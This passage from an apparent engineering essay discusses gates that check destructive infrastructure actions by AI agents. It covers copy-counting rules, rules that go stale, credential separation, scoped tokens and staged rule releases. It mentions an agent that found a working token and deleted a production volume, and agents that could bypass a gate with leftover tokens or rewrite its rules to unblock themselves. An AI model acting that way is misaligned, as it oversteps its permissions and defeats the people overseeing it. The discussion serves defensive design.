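| Volume first | Delete volume: ALLOW, snapshot exists | Delete snapshot: ALLOW, nothing uses it | No copy left |
| Snapshot first | Delete snapshot: ALLOW, nothing uses it | Delete volume: BLOCK, "no copy" | Volume survives |

Each verdict is correct under its own rule. Rechecking the facts at each write doesn't help either, because the snapshot does exist when the volume is deleted. The second step could also come from a different program, such as a job that removes all snapshots after 90 days. Similarly, in the October 2025 AWS outage, the design allowed both a write and a clean-up that together left a service without an address.

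Reviewing every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical. A gate that covers 40 types of action has 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples. It's easier to write a rule about the result. Let $c(s)$ be the number of complete copies of a dataset in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state after the proposed action. The rule

$$c(s') \ge 1$$

then applies to every action that could remove a copy. Volume A and its snapshot make two copies. Deleting either one leaves one, which is allowed, and deleting the other would leave none, which isn't. If two programs delete different copies at the same moment, both might count two, so they have to lock the dataset's record before counting.

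Unlike the separate rules, this rule needs a record of which volumes and snapshots contain the same data. Every clean-up job has to go through the gate. The rule would also keep the last copy of worthless data forever, so the company needs another way to delete it, perhaps with the owner's explicit approval.

A rule that checks each proposal separately can also miss harm that builds up in small steps. If each of an agent's plans may destroy at most one resource, 50 plans can still destroy 50. A daily cap of the kind Ray analysed solves that problem, but only for the quantity it limits.

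A gate can cause an outage when many sites apply it at once. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, and each stops advertising itself to the internet if it can't reach the data centres, because that usually means its own connection is bad. When the backbone failed in 2021, all the sites lost contact with the data centres and withdrew together. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. A better rule might keep a site online if all the others had withdrawn, but the site would need a way to learn that they had without using the backbone.

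These cases don't show how often agents combine permitted steps harmfully. Rules that refer to earlier events can catch some of these sequences, but the false alarms Kekatos and colleagues found suggest that such rules would also block a lot of good work unless someone tailors them to the system.

### Rules that go out of date

A rule can also become wrong while its text stays the same. At Cloudflare, the query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name but didn't specify a database. This was harmless for years because the account running the query could see only one database. Then engineers made a second one visible to improve security, and the query returned each column twice. They had no obvious reason to check the bot detector, which used the file.

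Google's London outage of 20 October 2026 involved a fixed rule in a power controller. Google Cloud (2026) reports that one of the data centre's two main supplies was switched off for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The controller was supposed to start the diesel generators when both supplies failed, but its sensors were on the grid side of the switches, where the disconnected supply still had voltage. The controller therefore treated that supply as available and didn't start the generators.

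Staff then tried to move the building to a standby supply remotely, but the controller blocked this for the same reason. A backup controller did not help, because it ran the same logic and read the same sensors. The batteries ran out before staff could find another way, and customers had problems for about six hours.

Google calls this a design flaw and a misconfiguration, so the rule was arguably wrong from the start. But as long as both switches stayed closed, voltage on the grid side was good evidence of power in the building. The repair work meant that the switches were no longer both closed, and the rule never checked for that. Google has since changed the logic to check the switches' positions as well as the voltage.

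The "referenced" rule for volumes depends on a similar condition. It looks for a volume's identifier in templates, jobs and recovery plans. If the accounting team moves its quarterly job to a new scheduling service in November and nobody adds that service to the rule, the gate finds no reference to volume B and removes "referenced" from its reasons for blocking. If volume B also has a recent snapshot, the gate allows the deletion. An auditor who replays the decision will get ALLOW again, because neither the rules nor the stored state contains the new service.

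Some outdated rules are easy to find. If the "data-platform" team is renamed but the approval list still has the old name, the gate blocks that team's deletions and someone complains. A rule that misses references is harder to find, because no one complains until the job fails.

The company could look for the missing service in the storage provider's log of attachments. Each time a program attaches a volume, a script could check that the gate has a recorded reference for that program. The new accounting job would appear as a mismatch the first time it ran. This method would miss a recovery plan that nobody has used yet, so the company would still need to ask teams to report new services. It could also put an expiry date on each rule to force someone to review it, but the review helps only if that person knows what has changed.

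### Keeping write access away from the agent

PocketOS's agent could bypass any rule because it could find a working token. The most direct remedy is to give the agent no write credentials. The agent sends its proposals to the gate, and only a separate program behind the gate holds a write token. The provider should also refuse deletions from every other identity. Otherwise the agent could still bypass the gate with a forgotten token it finds in a file.

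AOI, the cloud-repair system by Yang and colleagues, applies part of this idea. Its planning agent, the Observer, can't run commands. Only the Executor can make changes, using a fixed list of permitted commands, and AOI logs each of its actions. The Observer never gets raw command output, only another agent's summary of it.

The separation limits the damage from a bad plan, but it is weaker than a gate based on recorded facts. Yang and colleagues write that changes can happen only after the system has gathered and verified enough evidence, but the Observer, a language model working from summaries, decides when to call the Executor. The Executor can also write a corrected command after a failure, so the part with write access still uses a model. The only fixed check on a change is the list of permitted commands. If that list includes the command for deleting a volume without restricting its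 arguments, it allows any volume to be deleted, including the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues credit the separation for much of AOI's lead on AIOpsLab, but the benchmark score doesn't include harmful changes. A better test would be to run the same agents with and without the separation and count the writes that caused damage.

Scoped tokens, which work only for certain resources or actions, are easier to introduce. Railway offers tokens limited to an account, a workspace, or a single environment within a project. It also offers a login method with more detailed permissions for outside applications. A token for the staging environment couldn't have deleted production data. But PocketOS had created its token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and if a production token allows every action within production, such a token could still have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a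 token limited to domain changes, and Crane asks for limits by operation as well as by environment and resource.

Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and saves no token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and if it finds an old account token elsewhere, it can bypass the new connection. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

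The agent shouldn't be able to edit the gate's rules either, or it could change a refusal into a permission. A coding agent can do this without intending to evade the gate, for example when it "repairs" a rule that keeps blocking its work. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, let a coding agent draft changes to a program's written rules, but an operator has to approve each change in policy. They consider the method to have failed if the agent rewrites a rule merely to justify its own code.

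### Testing rules and releasing them in stages

CrowdStrike's automated tests for the new rule type used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. More cases of that kind wouldn't have found the fault. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value. It has also added a build-time check on the number of inputs and another check that prevents Falcon from reading past the end of the list. Either check would have stopped the crash, even with the same error in the validator.

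For the volume gate, an engineer could create test volumes that each break only one rule, such as one with an attachment and another with a legal hold. The engineer then disables one rule at a time and checks that a test fails. If every test still passes without the legal-hold rule, no test covers that rule, just as no CrowdStrike test covered the 21st field. Running these tests every night would also catch a lookup that stops working. The tests wouldn't reveal the new scheduling service, because nobody would have made a test volume for it.

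Castle and Rubeck provide some evidence that a perfect test result can mean little. They had a coding agent, using GPT-5.4-mini, build an invented application whose rules were incomplete. When a case exposed a missing or mistaken rule, an operator approved the correct behaviour, the agent revised the written rules and the code, and the case became a test. In one run, 8 of 14 cases led to these revisions. The researchers then compared three versions of the program on those 8 tests and on 21 withheld cases.

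| Version of the program | Accepted tests passed | Withheld cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the raw examples | 8 of 8 | 14 of 21 |
| Rebuilt from the revised written rules | 8 of 8 | 17 of 21 |
| Kept and repaired throughout | 8 of 8 | 16 of 21 |

All three versions passed every test but still got four to seven of the withheld cases wrong. A separate review compared the program's outputs with the written rules and found errors the tests had missed. The reviewer made mistakes of its own, so a person had to settle the disagreements. One run with one model can't establish which method is best.

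Since tests will miss some faults, companies also limit how far a bad rule can spread. CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small group of machines first, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then moves to larger groups. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million devices affected by the July 2024 update, stopping the update there would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 devices. Google promised to spread policy data gradually too. Cloudflare has built a system, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses them if a service's health gets worse.

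Staging has to cover the effects of a change as well as the change itself. In November 2025, Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, but each feature file generated from the cluster still went to the whole network. A query generated a new file every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

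A gradual release also delays urgent rules. A company that has just found a stolen token wants to block it everywhere at once, and detection rules lose value if they are delayed while attackers are active. During the release, two versions of the rules are in force, so the same proposal may get ALLOW in one region and BLOCK in another. Auditors can explain the difference only if each record includes the rule version.

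Watching for crashes works well for faults like CrowdStrike's, which appeared almost immediately. A rule that wrongly allows deletions doesn't crash anything, so the service looks healthy at every stage. To catch that kind of fault, a company could run the old and new rules on the same live proposals, enforce only the old verdicts, and have a person examine each case that changed from BLOCK to ALLOW. The comparison would expose an accidentally removed condition, but not the unregistered accounting job, which both versions would miss.
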